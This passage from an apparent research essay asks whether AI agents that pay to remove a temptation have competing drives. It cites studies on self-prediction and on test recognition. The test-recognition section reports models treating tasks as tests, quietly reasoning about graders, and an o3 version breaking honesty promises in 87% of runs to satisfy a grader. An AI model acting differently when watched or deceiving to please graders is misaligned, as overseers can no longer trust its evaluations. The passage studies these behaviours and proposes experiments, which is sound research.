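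Evidence of two preferences is not enough if one of them has no influence on what the agent does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, another open-weight model, as it moved around a small grid. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Changing the activations they tested had little effect on its moves, but replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision had a strong effect.

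Okcu and colleagues also measured which move the model preferred at each stage of its reasoning. Its preference changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. Competing drives could produce these changes, but so would a single evaluator that was still working out the best route.

### Are the agent's forecasts reliable?

Much of the case for simultaneous drives depends on the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, and language models are poor at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, including one of whether they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked what AI agents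 in general would do. Their answers therefore seemed to reflect a general idea of how AI systems behave.

The models also described themselves too favourably. An agent that always forecasts that it will resist temptation will be correct whenever it resists, even if the forecast had nothing to do with its decision to pay. This would make simultaneous drives look more likely than they are. The experimenters should check whether the forecasts rise and fall with behaviour across different rewards and delays.

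Training can improve the forecasts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. But Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changed the behaviour, so a trained model's forecasts partly described how it behaved before the training.

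A better solution might be to tell the agent accurately how often its copies pressed the button in earlier runs. Suppose they pressed it in 3 of 100. If the agent believes this and values waiting at 1.23 credits more than pressing, insurance against a 3% chance of pressing is worth about 0.04 credits to it. An agent that still pays 0.8 credits must have another reason. The experimenters could check whether the agent believes the record by offering it bets on what the next copy will do.

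### What if the agent recognises the test?

An agent that suspects it is being tested may pay for the deletion because it thinks the experimenters will score prudence well. This gives it a reason to bind itself even if it has no internal conflict. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, treated a conflict between graders and users as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

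A model's beliefs about its grader can greatly affect whether it keeps a promise. Højmark and colleagues studied a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. It broke an explicit promise to be honest in 87% of runs when documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

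Researchers could use the same method to test whether an agent binds itself to please a grader. They could train one copy to believe that graders reward paying for deletions while users dislike it, and another to believe the opposite. If the first copy paid much more often, it would probably be trying to please the grader. If both paid equally often, that explanation would be less likely, provided the training had changed their beliefs.

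Reading the agent's reasoning would not be a sufficient check. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. Experimenters can at least make the button less suspicious by placing it in an ordinary task. They can also warn the agent that deletions sometimes fail, because a deleted button that reappeared unexpectedly would look like a trick.

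### Are "one goal" and "several drives" two descriptions of the same network?

Suppose an agent has a drive for thoroughness that values waiting at 8 and pressing a button at 2, and a drive for speed that values them at 1 and 5. If the agent adds these values, waiting totals 9 and pressing totals 7, so it waits. An agent with a single goal that assigned those totals would also wait. If a countdown doubles the strength of the drive for speed, the totals become 10 and 12, and the agent presses the button. We could still describe this agent as having one goal that values the options differently during a countdown.

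If the drives produce choices by adding up their values, a single evaluator can be written that makes the same choices. The two descriptions can still imply different results when someone changes the agent. If the drives are separate inside the network, removing the one for speed should leave an agent that values waiting at 8 and pressing at 2. If the network stores only the totals, there may be no part whose removal would have this effect.

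Dulberg and colleagues' two agents had the same four needs, and both learned to keep them near their targets. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one need at a level neither agent had encountered before. The agent with four networks kept meeting the other three needs, but the agent with one network became much worse at meeting them and did not clearly recover. So it was useful to know that one agent had separate drives, even though either agent's earlier behaviour could have been described without them.

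Networks that nobody designed to have separate parts may fall somewhere in between. In Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, about half of the neurons for each aim were shared. Treating the aims as separate might let us predict the effect of switching off the unshared neurons, but not the shared ones. The number of drives in such a network may depend on which changes we want to predict.
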